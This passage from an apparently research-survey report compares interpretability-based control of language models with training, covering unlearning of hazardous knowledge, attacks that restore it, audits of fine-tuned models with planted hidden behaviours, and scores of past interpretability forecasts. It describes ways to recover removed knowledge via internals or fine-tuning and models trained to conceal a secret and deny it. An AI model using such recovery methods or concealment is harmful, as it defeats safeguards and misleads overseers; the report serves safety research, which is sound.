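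The one exception is in very small networks, where writing weights directly did add ability. Astra wrote the weights of several game-playing programs from scratch, without running them. Its network for a simplified version of the game Breakout scored 517, against 25 for a network that Takehi and colleagues had trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for 500 million steps. The trained networks scored higher on the other two games, narrowly on Asterix and clearly on Seaquest. Maier describes Astra's networks as hand-designed programs translated into weights, such as one that works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. This approach works only if someone can write down an algorithm for the task, and nobody can do that for most of what a language model does. The largest network Astra wrote, for Go on a small board, had 1.5 million weights, about one five-hundredth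 as many as Qwen3.5-0.8B.

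## Removing knowledge

A developer may want to remove knowledge from a trained model because it could help someone build a weapon or because it is private. So far, neither further training nor methods that act on internals do this reliably once a model has finished training. Methods that act on internals look well suited to the job because, if researchers can find where a model keeps its knowledge of virology, they should be able to remove it and leave the rest. But most methods only stop a model from showing what it knows. The approaches that come closest to real removal keep the knowledge out of most of the weights from the start.

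### Three meanings of forgetting

A developer who asks for unlearning could mean any of three things:

1. The model does not say it. Asked in the ordinary way, it gives no useful answer.
2. The model cannot be led to say it, even by someone who writes clever prompts, trains the model further or alters its weights.
3. The model does not contain it. It is about the same as a model that never read the material.

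*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes between suppressing outputs, resisting attempts at recovery and approximating a retrained model. Suppressing outputs is enough for a company that only sells access to its model, as long as prompts can't draw out the knowledge. A company that publishes its weights needs full resistance to recovery, since anyone can then train the model or examine and alter its internals.

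Researchers usually measure unlearning with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for more dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) withheld 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about as well on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute. Researchers use MMLU to check that a model keeps the rest of its knowledge.

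Each WMDP question has four answers, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, the share of answers it knows is

share known = (accuracy − 25) / 75

Zephyr-7B scores 64.3% on the biology test and 44.7% on the cybersecurity test, or about 52% and 26% after correcting for guessing. It therefore has less cybersecurity knowledge to remove.

The relearning test addresses the second goal. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) trains the unlearned model on a few dozen texts from the forget set, the material it was meant to lose, and then measures its accuracy again. A stricter version trains the model on some of the facts and tests it on others that can't be inferred from them. The model can't learn the tested facts from this training, so any that return must have been there already. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger ran this version in 2024 and recovered 88%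 of the original accuracy, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

### Making the model stop saying it

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. It adjusts the weights θ to raise the loss, the model's prediction error, on the forget set:

θ ← θ + η × gradient of the loss on the forget set

Here η is the size of the step. The loss has no upper limit, so the method can keep raising it until the model is useless. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the unwanted texts like the rejected answers in DPO, and its updates shrink as those texts become improbable. Developers usually add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on a retain set of harmless text.

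McKinney and colleagues build that penalty into each step. They estimate a matrix G that records how strongly the model's outputs on harmless text depend on each weight and on each pair of weights together. Their method, K-FADE, moves the weights along G⁻¹g, where g is the gradient that increases the loss on the forget set.

Suppose a model has two weights, g is (1, 1), and G is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so that harmless text depends heavily on the first weight. The disturbance to harmless text is roughly half of δᵀGδ, where δ is the change in the weights. A plain step of (1, 1) causes a disturbance of 50.5. A step of about (0.02, 1.98), in the direction of G⁻¹g = (0.01, 1), makes the same progress on forgetting but causes a disturbance of only about 2. ROME's matrix C plays a similar role for a single fact, but K-FADE doesn't require anyone to specify where the knowledge is or what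 the weights represent.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) also adjusts weights by gradient descent, but it aims at activations. Its loss has two parts:

loss = average over forget set of ‖h − c·u‖² + α × average over retain set of ‖h − h₀‖²

The direction u is random and fixed before training, and c is a constant. The first part pushes the activations h on dangerous text towards c·u, which scrambles the input to later layers. The second part keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values, h₀. RMU is a hybrid of training and interpretability, but it is closer to training because the random direction doesn't represent anything that anyone has identified.

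McKinney and colleagues compared RMU and K-FADE with ELM on Zephyr-7B. ELM is a trained method that also penalises loss of fluency. The last column shows how far each method changed the model's word probabilities on 30,000 everyday instructions.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | Fluency (of 10) | Change on everyday text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3 | 44.7 | 58.4 | 7.2 | 0 |
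| ELM | 29.8 | 27.3 | 56.7 | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 27.1 | 57.5 | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1 | 27.7 | 57.2 | 6.91 | 0.029 |

All three methods reduce the model's score on the targeted knowledge almost to chance and lower its general knowledge score by about one or two points. They differ in their side effects. RMU and K-FADE both made the model produce gibberish on some texts about viruses or hacking, including harmless ones. ELM caused smaller changes on nearly everything and damaged the model's programming ability, so that it gave irrelevant replies to simple C programs.

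#### Switching off features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offered a way to target the knowledge itself. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell and colleagues (2024) counted how often each SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B fired on texts related to bioweapons and on Wikipedia articles. They discarded features that fired too often on Wikipedia, for example on more than 1% of tokens, ranked the rest by how often they fired on the dangerous texts, and kept the top few. Whenever one of these features fired, they set it to a fixed negative value.

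The negative value was essential. An abstract published by the research programme MATS reports that setting features to zero was ineffective. If a feature fires at strength 3, setting it to zero subtracts 3 units of its direction from the residual stream, whereas setting it to −20 subtracts 23. The need for the larger subtraction suggests that the method works less by deleting knowledge than by disrupting the model's activations, much as RMU does. Applied to several features at once, the method could suppress several topics, but its side effects were similar to RMU's or larger.

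*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) changes the rule for setting the features. Its method kept more of the model's harmless knowledge than either RMU or the 2024 version, so SAEs may have caught up with RMU on side effects. But the intervention doesn't change the weights, so anyone who runs the model can omit it, and it can only help a provider who keeps control of the model.

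#### Editing the parts that hold the knowledge

Some researchers locate the components behind particular facts and change only those. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that switching off a single SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B and 9B cut the probability of a correct answer by about 60%, roughly three times the effect of switching off a single neuron. The paper's editing method, FeatureErase, removed private facts more often than neuron-based methods, held up better on rephrased questions and did less damage to the model's general abilities. A lower answer probability is evidence for the first goal but not the other two.

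*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) uses a model's unsupported or unstable answers to help identify which components to change. It brought WMDP accuracy close to chance and preserved MMLU performance better than aggressive training-based unlearning did.

Removing a whole subject this way is much harder than removing one fact. Shone and Dunlap traced 18 facts through individual neurons, and for 15 of them, deletion meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons. If each of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP needed 273 neurons of its own, they would take up about 540,000 neurons in a model that has about 460,000. Many facts must therefore share neurons, so deleting dangerous ones could damage harmless ones too, as with the neuron for "John". The model may also give a plausible wrong answer in place of the deleted fact. When Shone and Dunlap suppressed the neurons that identify Gabriel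 García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges.

Training is slightly ahead on the first goal. K-FADE and ELM suppress dangerous answers as well as RMU does, and K-FADE has the least effect on everyday text. Located edits look promising for removing single facts. For whole subjects, they have reportedly outperformed cruder forms of training, but they have not yet beaten a method as careful as K-FADE on the same test.

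### When someone tries to get it back

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) tested unlearned models against attempts to recover the removed knowledge, either by changing only the prompt or by altering the model's internals. The original model scored 64.5% on WMDP biology. The table gives scores after unlearning, after an optimised prompt and after the more successful of two attacks on internals. The last column shows how much of the lost accuracy that attack restored.

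| Method | After unlearning | Prompt attack | Attack on internals | Loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0 | 27.4 | 61.2 | 91% |
| Adaptive RMU | 29.4 | 41.3 | 61.4 | 91% |
| RSV | 27.8 | 32.6 | 50.4 | 62% |
| NPO, penalty on outputs (KL) | 28.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 | 75% |
| NPO, squared-error penalty (MSE) | 27.0 | 31.0 | 60.5 | 89% |

RMU, its adaptive version and RSV all target activations, while NPO targets outputs, and neither group is safe from attacks on the model's internals. RSV resisted best on biology, but on cybersecurity these attacks restored 79% of what it had removed. Across all five methods, they restored 76% to 92% of the removed cybersecurity knowledge, with NPO doing slightly worse than the activation-based methods. The paper's proposed remedy, which involves random noise, barely helped against these attacks. With the remedy, RMU's score after the attack fell only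 from 61.2% to 58.1%, and the first NPO version's score rose from 55.5% to 62.7%.

RMU's result against the prompt attack is more encouraging, because many users can only send text. But one failed attack is weak evidence, and other researchers have had more success with prompts. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), from Microsoft Research, describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten specific information, but changed questions and strategic prompts could still recover it. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports recovery in up to 84.3% of tests.

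Some newer methods are reportedly more resistant to having the knowledge recovered. *KUDA* (2026), which targets activations, as RMU does, withstood a check for traces of memorised text, a prompt attack and an attempt to recover knowledge by storing the weights at lower precision. None of these tests involved further training, the attack to which unlearning has been most vulnerable. *Downgrade to Upgrade* studies that weakness and finds that simpler optimisers (the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes) make unlearning harder to reverse. However, one of the simplest removed less knowledge to begin with.

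A provider that sells fine-tuning has another option. Its customers may undo the unlearning by accident, simply by training the model on something else. McKinney and colleagues repair this by adding the original unlearning update again:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

Reapplying the update takes almost no computation, and it worked consistently better with K-FADE's update than with those of other methods. It does not protect a model whose weights are public, because someone who has worked to restore dangerous knowledge will not reapply the update.

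No method applied after training achieves the second goal. RMU may be good enough against some prompts, and a provider can add refusal training and filters, but an attacker who has the weights can recover most of what any method in the table removed.

### Looking inside unlearned models

The November 2026 study by Shone and Dunlap helps explain why recovery is so easy. They examined 23 public models from which other researchers had tried to remove cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网) reported the detailed figures.

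In WMDP, a model normally chooses A, B, C or D, and some of the 23 models did this barely better than chance. Shone and Dunlap first removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. 14 of the 23 models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

The remaining models may not have lost the knowledge either. Models unlearned with K-FADE and with CUT, an activation-based method from *The WMDP Benchmark*, ranked the correct answer first only 32% to 47% of the time. The unlearning had shifted their activations in one direction whenever they processed a cybersecurity question. When Shone and Dunlap removed that shift, the models ranked the correct answer first 72% to 84% of the time. So K-FADE, which has the best scores for side effects, also seems to have left much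 of the knowledge in place.

The methods hid the models' knowledge in two main ways. Some created something like a backdoor triggered by cybersecurity text. When the model read such text, a disturbance spread through its later computation and spoiled the answer. The methods that look most successful on the ordinary test are in this group. Training with RMU's loss could produce such a mechanism because it rewards one abnormal response to dangerous text and normal behaviour everywhere else.

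In other models, trained with gradient ascent, NPO, its variant SimNPO, or TAR (a method designed to resist tampering), the correct answer seemed to form in the middle layers and was then suppressed near the output. Some neurons that are active on all text had become 3 to 50 times as strong, or hundreds of times as strong under TAR. In several models, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

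These results are strong evidence that the knowledge was hidden, but they only measure whether a model can recognize the right answer. A model that picks it out of four options might be unable to produce it without seeing them, let alone use it in an attack. The scores also depend on the tool used. When *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* applied the logit lens, an older technique for reading predictions out of a model's middle layers, the two NPO models scored only 27.5% on cybersecurity. An auditor with only that tool might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

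#### What else the neurons were good for

Shone and Dunlap's other tests support using a model's internals for inspection more than for control. The neurons they used steered the model about as well as trained methods did, and detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages.

The largest gains came in an audit of fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap collected 68 LoRAs, of which 58 had given a model a hidden behaviour and 10 were clean. The models in one family, named after the party game Taboo, give hints about a secret word but never say it, and deny it even when someone guesses correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 models with hidden behaviours nine times, three times with each of three sets of tools. It was not told how the models had been trained.

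| Tools | Correct findings |
|---|---|
| Model outputs only | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the main directions of change from fine-tuning | 61% |
| The same, plus neuron readings | 75% |

One model was trained to bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. The neurons account for 14 of the 35 points gained, and the simpler steering tool accounts for the other 21. The neuron method compares a fine-tuned model with its original version, which outsiders may not have. Another copy of Claude Opus 5.5 graded the findings against descriptions of the training, and nobody has such descriptions for a model with an unknown fault.

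This kind of inspection is useful for unlearning. A developer can score well on the first goal by training alone, but a low score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show whether the model still contains the knowledge. To find out, someone has to inspect the model's internals or try to recover the knowledge.

### Keeping knowledge out during training

The surest way to meet the third goal is to leave dangerous texts out of the pretraining data. The model then never learns the subject, so an attacker has to teach it. Anthropic has tried this with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

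Filtering has its own drawbacks. *selective gradient masking* points out that labelling billions of documents is expensive and prone to error, and that harmless documents, such as chemistry textbooks, often contain some harmful information. Filtering also produces a single model with a fixed set of abilities. A developer who wants to offer virology knowledge to vetted laboratories but withhold it from everyone else has to train two models. Covering every combination of four such subjects takes 16 models.

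Gradient routing gets all 16 from a single training run. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a version called GRAM, which AE Studio developed with Anthropic:

1. The researchers add extra neurons to every layer and divide them into modules, one for each sensitive subject.
2. On ordinary text, the model learns in the usual way.
3. On virology text, the model can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but only the virology module learns. The general weights stay frozen.
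4. After training, the developer keeps the module for trusted users or deletes it for everyone else.

The researchers used GRAM to train models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed the ability about as well as filtering the training data, with no loss of general performance. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge with a small amount of further training, GRAM was about as resistant as filtering, while knowledge removed by an unlearning method applied after training was easy to restore. GRAM matched filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and getting around it took relatively more resources as the models grew.

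An earlier Anthropic project, dated to late 2025 on its *Alignment Science Blog*, also confined dangerous knowledge to a removable part of the weights. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as much retraining as after traditional unlearning. The method also did better than filtering, especially when the labels were imperfect. One plausible reason is that an unlabeled dangerous document still tends to update the weights that already predict such text best, and the developer later removes those weights.

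These are early results. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. The researchers measured how well the models predict text, not whether they could help with a real task. A model with 5 billion parameters is also small. Some dangerous knowledge may overlap so much with general science that no method can separate the two cleanly, which would limit filtering and routing as much as it limits neuron editing.

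Neither approach helps with a model that already exists. In that case, a developer could apply unlearning to the model and then distil it, which means training a new network to imitate its outputs. The new network never receives the old weights, so hidden knowledge that never affects the outputs should not carry over. But if the old model still favours correct answers, as the 14 models that ranked them first did, a new network trained on its full probabilities for cybersecurity text may pick up the preferences that unlearning was supposed to remove. Training the new network only on other subjects, or only on text the old model generates, would reduce that risk. The developer still has to pay for a large training run, though it may be cheaper than starting again with filtered data.

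Training therefore clearly leads on the third goal, and on the second when an attacker can get the weights. GRAM counts as a training method, even though its last step deletes a component from the model. The developer knows what that component contains because training on labelled data put that knowledge there, so nobody had to find or interpret anything in a finished model.

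## How predictions about interpretability have fared

People have made public predictions about interpretability since at least 2019, but few can be scored yet. Many have deadlines in 2027 or later, and for others, the forecasters never said what result would prove them wrong. Among the settled ones, predictions that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would beat simpler methods did badly. Hardly any of the predictions are about controlling a model rather than understanding it.

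Each prediction is rated right, wrong, open or too vague to score. A company's goal is weaker evidence of what it expects than a forecast is, because the people who set the goal may not expect to reach it.

### Ten predictions about one paper

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who had long complained that interpretability lacked practical uses, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. The paper appeared later that month and described the features behind Golden Gate Claude. The full wording of the predictions is on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions about the future, under *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

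| What the paper would contain | Casper's probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People judging whether features make sense | 99% | Yes |
| Changing the strength of hand-picked features | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through SAE features that beats methods like LoRA | 20% | No |
| Using an SAE to block abilities absent from its training data | 20% | No |
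| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in that data | 25% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new fault absent from that data | 5% | No |
| Detecting unusual inputs without examples of them | 15% | No |
| Adversarial training on SAE features | 10% | No |
| Arbitrary edits, not chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | No |

Casper considered the first three likely because earlier papers had already reported similar results. Several of the other seven would have shown that an SAE could match other methods on a practical task.

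Casper judged the outcomes himself in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024). When a reader asked whether the steering examples in Anthropic's paper counted as a practical task, Casper replied that they did not show the method was competitive. He said that Anthropic had started from features the SAE happened to find, whereas a fair test would start from a fixed list of edits, and that it had not compared its edits with any other method. He conceded that such a comparison is hard because training an SAE takes a lot of computation before the first edit.

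Casper also gave the paper a score, adding 1 − p for each thing it did and subtracting p for each thing it didn't do, where p is the probability:

score = (0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20) − (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = −0.74

This is the number of things the paper did, 3, minus the number Casper expected, 3.74. It shows that the paper fell short of Casper's expectations, but it doesn't measure how good the predictions were.

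The Brier score does. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (p − outcome)²

Casper's ten predictions have a Brier score of 0.022, where zero is perfect and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The score is the average of the squared errors of the ten predictions, which sum to 0.2226. The worst prediction was the 25% for fixing a known harmful behaviour, which adds 0.0625 to that sum.

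That is very good, and the verdict is right, but only a badly mistaken forecaster would have failed this test. The first three predictions were easy. The other seven score 0.026, but we can't tell from them whether Casper was slightly too hopeful. Their probabilities add up to 1, so on average one of the seven should have happened. But if they were independent, all seven would fail about a third of the time even with perfectly chosen probabilities.

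The Manifold question was whether anyone would publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten within a year, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet, which would require at least five of the seven harder ones. The market's probability was 16% in April 2025, with little more than a month to go, and the question resolved to no on 2 June. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.026. Only 18 people traded, and the person who ran the question invited objections and then presumed that the answer was no. Adding this score to Casper's would count much of the same evidence twice.

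### A second set, on competitiveness

Later in 2024, Casper made eight more predictions, about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Each required the SAE to be competitive with a suitable baseline. Casper gave the highest probability, 60%, to the SAE being used to find and fix a harmful behaviour as effectively as fine-tuning and unlearning could. Few published forecasts bear more directly on whether control through internals can compete with training.

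Casper's eight predictions about the next SAE paper are hard to score. A member of DeepMind's team pointed out that a laboratory with one of the predicted results would probably publish it alone, and that its next SAE paper might not be about practical uses at all. They advised Casper to attach dates to the predictions instead. Casper replied that his eight probabilities added up to only 1.65 expected successes, which seemed reasonable for one paper, but he granted the point and promised not to complain much if the paper did one thing really well.

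If none of the eight predicted events happened, the Brier score would be 0.066, and the 60% prediction would account for about two-thirds of it. Unlearning results since then suggest that 60% was too high. SAE features at first did no better than RMU, and a later version kept more harmless knowledge but works only while a provider controls the model. The verdict is too vague because what counts as "the next paper" depends on how laboratories divide their work.

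Neel Nanda of DeepMind posed a forecasting question on whether SAEs or similar methods would beat baselines at a practical task within a year. Casper was also optimistic about this, putting the chance above the market's 63%.

### DeepMind's reversal on sparse autoencoders

DeepMind's team predicted that SAE probes would generalise better than ordinary probes to inputs unlike the training examples, because an SAE probe uses only a few features, each of which is supposed to stand for one concept. An ordinary probe computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

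The researchers tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and the ordinary probes generalised better. In March 2025 they announced that they were giving SAE research lower priority, and in December they wrote that the prediction "by and large seems to have been false". The prediction was wrong, and this is the clearest verdict in the record because the team said what it expected, ran the test and reported the failure.

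Other work supports this conclusion. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs did about as well as SAEs in conditions that should favour SAEs, such as scarce data and mislabelled examples. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the findings became "substantially more negative" as the work went on. Newer SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately but were no better at probing in difficult conditions. Nanda worked on both projects, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

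In at least one result, however, SAE features made better classifiers for spotting personal information in text, though worse ones when all the text was in English.

DeepMind's team still considers SAEs good for finding things that nobody thought to look for, such as a goal hidden in a model. When researchers know what they are looking for, the team thinks building a dataset of examples works better.

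The team also said that in 2024 it would have been confident that SAEs would help to suppress something as abstract as evaluation awareness. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, SAE features did no better than an ordinary steering vector. The expectation was wrong in the one case tested, but the team wrote it down only after seeing the result.

Even successes can look weaker later. In 2024, Casper praised a study that used SAE features to remove a gender bias from a small classifier without the labels normally needed. Researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well on that task. The original result is still valid, but it is no longer good evidence that the task required an SAE.

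### Anthropic's deadlines

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That leaves less than four weeks if the deadline is the start of 2027, or more than a year if it is the end.

The word "most" is a bigger difficulty, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Researchers can measure the share detected only when they have planted the problems themselves. In the audit by Shone and Dunlap, Claude Opus 5.5 identified planted behaviours correctly 75% of the time when it had neuron readings. Results were less encouraging in a larger test, in which researchers gave AI investigators 13 sets of tools and 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The most successful tools used only the models' inputs and outputs. Interpretability tools helped with the models that were easiest to audit.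 With harder models, including those trained more robustly to conceal the behaviour, tools that had helped with the easier ones often made the investigators perform worse. Sometimes a tool revealed the right answer and the investigator failed to use it.

These results fall short of reliable detection. Anthropic will almost certainly miss the goal if the deadline is read strictly, but the outcome is still uncertain on the looser reading.

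Amodei also wrote that he "would bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. It is too early to judge that prediction as well. He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so by his own dates the diagnostic tool might come years too late.

Anthropic has since published more formal goals, many of them with dates, in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* quotes the company as calling these goals "ambitious but achievable" and accepting that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it.

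Anthropic included interpretability in a goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", named after the document that sets out how it wants its model to behave. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all its recent system cards include evidence from it. In the same update, it retired the goal while it considers which alignment goals are most effective. It had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately flawed models less than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the constitution, because it found nothing this way that existing reviews had missed.

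No goal now on the roadmap sets a date for interpretability. Anthropic met this part of the goal by bringing interpretability into its assessments. But using interpretability in every assessment doesn't show how many problems it helps to find.

Anthropic also promised in its roadmap to build an internal team or system that could attack its safeguards more effectively than outside experts. To test this, it compared an automated attacker with the best human entries on eight questions for each of three generations of safeguards. The automated attacker did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Anthropic judged its own success on this goal too, but the test was clear because it published what it counted, which it has not done for interpretability.

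### Markets and a survey

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, runs the largest prediction market on interpretability and personally decides its outcome. The Manifold market, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern …?*, had 789 traders and stood at 26% on 9 May 2026. A pattern counts only if AI researchers and cognitive scientists would not have recognised it in 2006.

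Yudkowsky's example of a result he would reject is the ROME edit that made GPT-J place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Programs from the early decades of AI could already store a tower's location. GPT-J could also give directions from Berlin to the tower's new location, but the edit didn't reveal how. He would likewise reject a map made of coordinates, or an older statistical method that a model had rediscovered. A later clarification gives talking like a person as an example of an ability that remains unexplained.

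The question is open for a few more weeks. If the answer is no, a forecast of 26% will have a Brier score of 0.068. A no would be a bad sign for deep understanding but little evidence about control. Developers can steer models along directions for flattery, refusal and being tested, which people already understood in 2006, without discovering any new kind of thought.

Manifold's commercial question, *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get via mechanistic interpretability …?*, has more to do with usefulness. It covers revenue in 2028. In September 2025, its 16 traders gave a 64% chance to at least $10 million, including 5% for $1 billion or more. The creator will estimate the answer in 2030 and plans to include revenue that is hard to trace. That invites disputes, because a company such as Goodfire could earn money from diagnosis, scientific discovery or better training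 data without selling control of any model.

Some questions can't be scored. Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, which runs until 2055, stood at 33% in April 2026 with eight traders. The title refers to an amount of progress, but Manifold labels the figure as a chance, so 33% could mean that a third of the work is done or that there is a one-in-three chance of finishing it.

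Eric Ho of Goodfire made a much bolder prediction. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, he said that people will have fully decoded neural networks by 2028, and admitted to being "very biased". It is too early to judge the prediction, but there is a long way to go if Jacob Hilton is right that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's internals.

AI researchers as a group were more pessimistic. In late 2023, the research organisation AI Impacts asked them whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only about a fifth thought this was more likely than not. This prediction is also unresolved, and it sets a higher standard than Amodei's goal because a laboratory could understand its model's choices without giving users any way to check them.

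### Claims that never faced a test

Some claims came too early. In a 2023 briefing to the US president and a later statement to the UK Parliament, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrongly claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the concern that AI models are "black boxes". *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts how researchers at leading laboratories contradicted the firm. Nanda replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false.

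Casper blamed such claims partly on how Anthropic presented its research. Readers of *EIS XIII* objected that the firm was responsible for its own false claim and that Anthropic had been open about how much work remained. Casper accepted most of this but still thought broad headlines about "interpretable features" encouraged the mistake.

Chris Olah's prediction is too vague to score because it gave no dates or levels of ability. In November 2019, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger reported that Olah expected interpretability to become harder and then easier as models improve. On this view, weak models use simple concepts, better ones use confused concepts, and still better ones use crisp concepts that people can recognise. The concepts might become alien in models far beyond human ability. Cammarata's retrained image model fits the predicted shift towards easier interpretation, since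 its neurons were much easier to interpret than those of the older version. Lampinen and colleagues found the opposite tendency in Gemma 3, where the meaning of a direction was less stable in the larger models.

Olah recalled in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that by 2023 he regarded superposition, in which a model packs more concepts into its activations than it has neurons, as the field's most important problem. In May 2024, after the SAE results, he told the *New York Times* that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". It is not yet clear whether he was right. Researchers could extract millions of features from a large model, but DeepMind's experience suggests that this removed less of the difficulty than Olah hoped. Cammarata's work suggests that neurons were never as mixed up as the field had feared, in which case superposition was a smaller problem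 than it seemed and SAEs deserve less credit for solving it.

Sceptics have been vague too. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a discussion that followed the first successes with SAE-like methods, one participant called current work "very far from being useful" but allowed that a method can start that way and slowly become useful. Near-complete reverse engineering still looks distant, but Anthropic found a use for a steering vector in its 2025 tests. The prediction is consistent with both because "very far" had no date or measure attached.

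When DeepMind's team explained its change of direction in December 2025, Dan Hendrycks wrote that "this outcome was entirely foreseeable". He says he deliberately left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, and in 2022 he and Woodside published several criticisms of the field. This makes his scepticism credible. It looks sound on reverse engineering, but it is too vague to score because he did not predict that a particular method would fail by a particular date.

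### How far the record can guide a forecast

| Date | Prediction or goal | Subject | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Olah: better models become easier to interpret | Understanding | Too vague |
| 2023 | Andreessen Horowitz: the black-box problem is solved | Understanding | Wrong |
| 2023 | Survey: users in 2028 probably won't know AI's true reasons | Understanding | Open |
| May 2024 | Casper: three simple results likely, seven harder ones unlikely | Mixed | Right |
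| May 2024 | Olah: superposition no longer looks like a roadblock | Understanding | Open |
| 2024 | Casper: SAEs will probably match training at fixing a behaviour | Control | Too vague |
| 2024 | DeepMind: SAE probes will generalise better | Detection | Wrong |
| 2024, recalled in 2025 | DeepMind: SAEs will help steer against abstract concepts | Control | Wrong in one case |
| April 2025 | Amodei: detect most problems by 2027 | Detection | Open |
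| April 2025 | Amodei: dependable diagnosis by 2030 to 2035 | Detection | Open |
| April 2025 | Manifold: 16% for eight of Casper's ten | Mixed | Right |
| September 2025 | Manifold: 64% for revenue of $10 million or more in 2028 | Commercial use | Open |
| May 2026 | Manifold: 26% for an unfamiliar pattern | Understanding | Open |
| Undated | Ho: networks fully decoded by 2028 | Understanding | Open |

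Five of these predictions have been at least partly settled, and four of the five concern SAEs in 2024 and 2025. Those four amount to little more than one observation, that a popular technique fell short of its supporters' expectations. Counting them as separate failures of interpretability leads to too much pessimism.

People also remember selectively, so the table omits failed hopes that nobody wrote down. DeepMind's expectation about steering is on record because the team chose to admit it, and Hendrycks remarked that most people who change direction do so quietly. The table also omits surprises, since none of these forecasters predicted that a steering vector would help test a leading model in 2025, or that steering with a single vector would rise from 30% to 84% of prompting's score on AxBench.

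The SAE record is a reason to give lower odds to predictions that a method will perform better because people can interpret its parts, if the method hasn't yet beaten a simple baseline. It is not a reason to doubt ordinary steering vectors, which were often that baseline, and it is even less relevant to hybrids, whose recent gains came from gradient descent.

The remaining deadlines are mostly for detection, and whether they are met may not settle much about control either. On AxBench, the probe that was best at detecting concepts was one of the worst methods for steering. Anthropic could fully meet its 2027 goal and still have to retrain its models to fix the problems it found.

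## Milestones that would show competitiveness

Many past predictions about interpretability were impossible to score because nobody had said what result would prove them wrong. Each of the six milestones below has a threshold to be met by the end of 2029. Sceptics expect training to keep its lead, optimists expect control through internals to catch up, and others expect the two to merge. A milestone is useful if these three groups disagree about how likely it is to be met.

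### Matching fine-tuning on a large model

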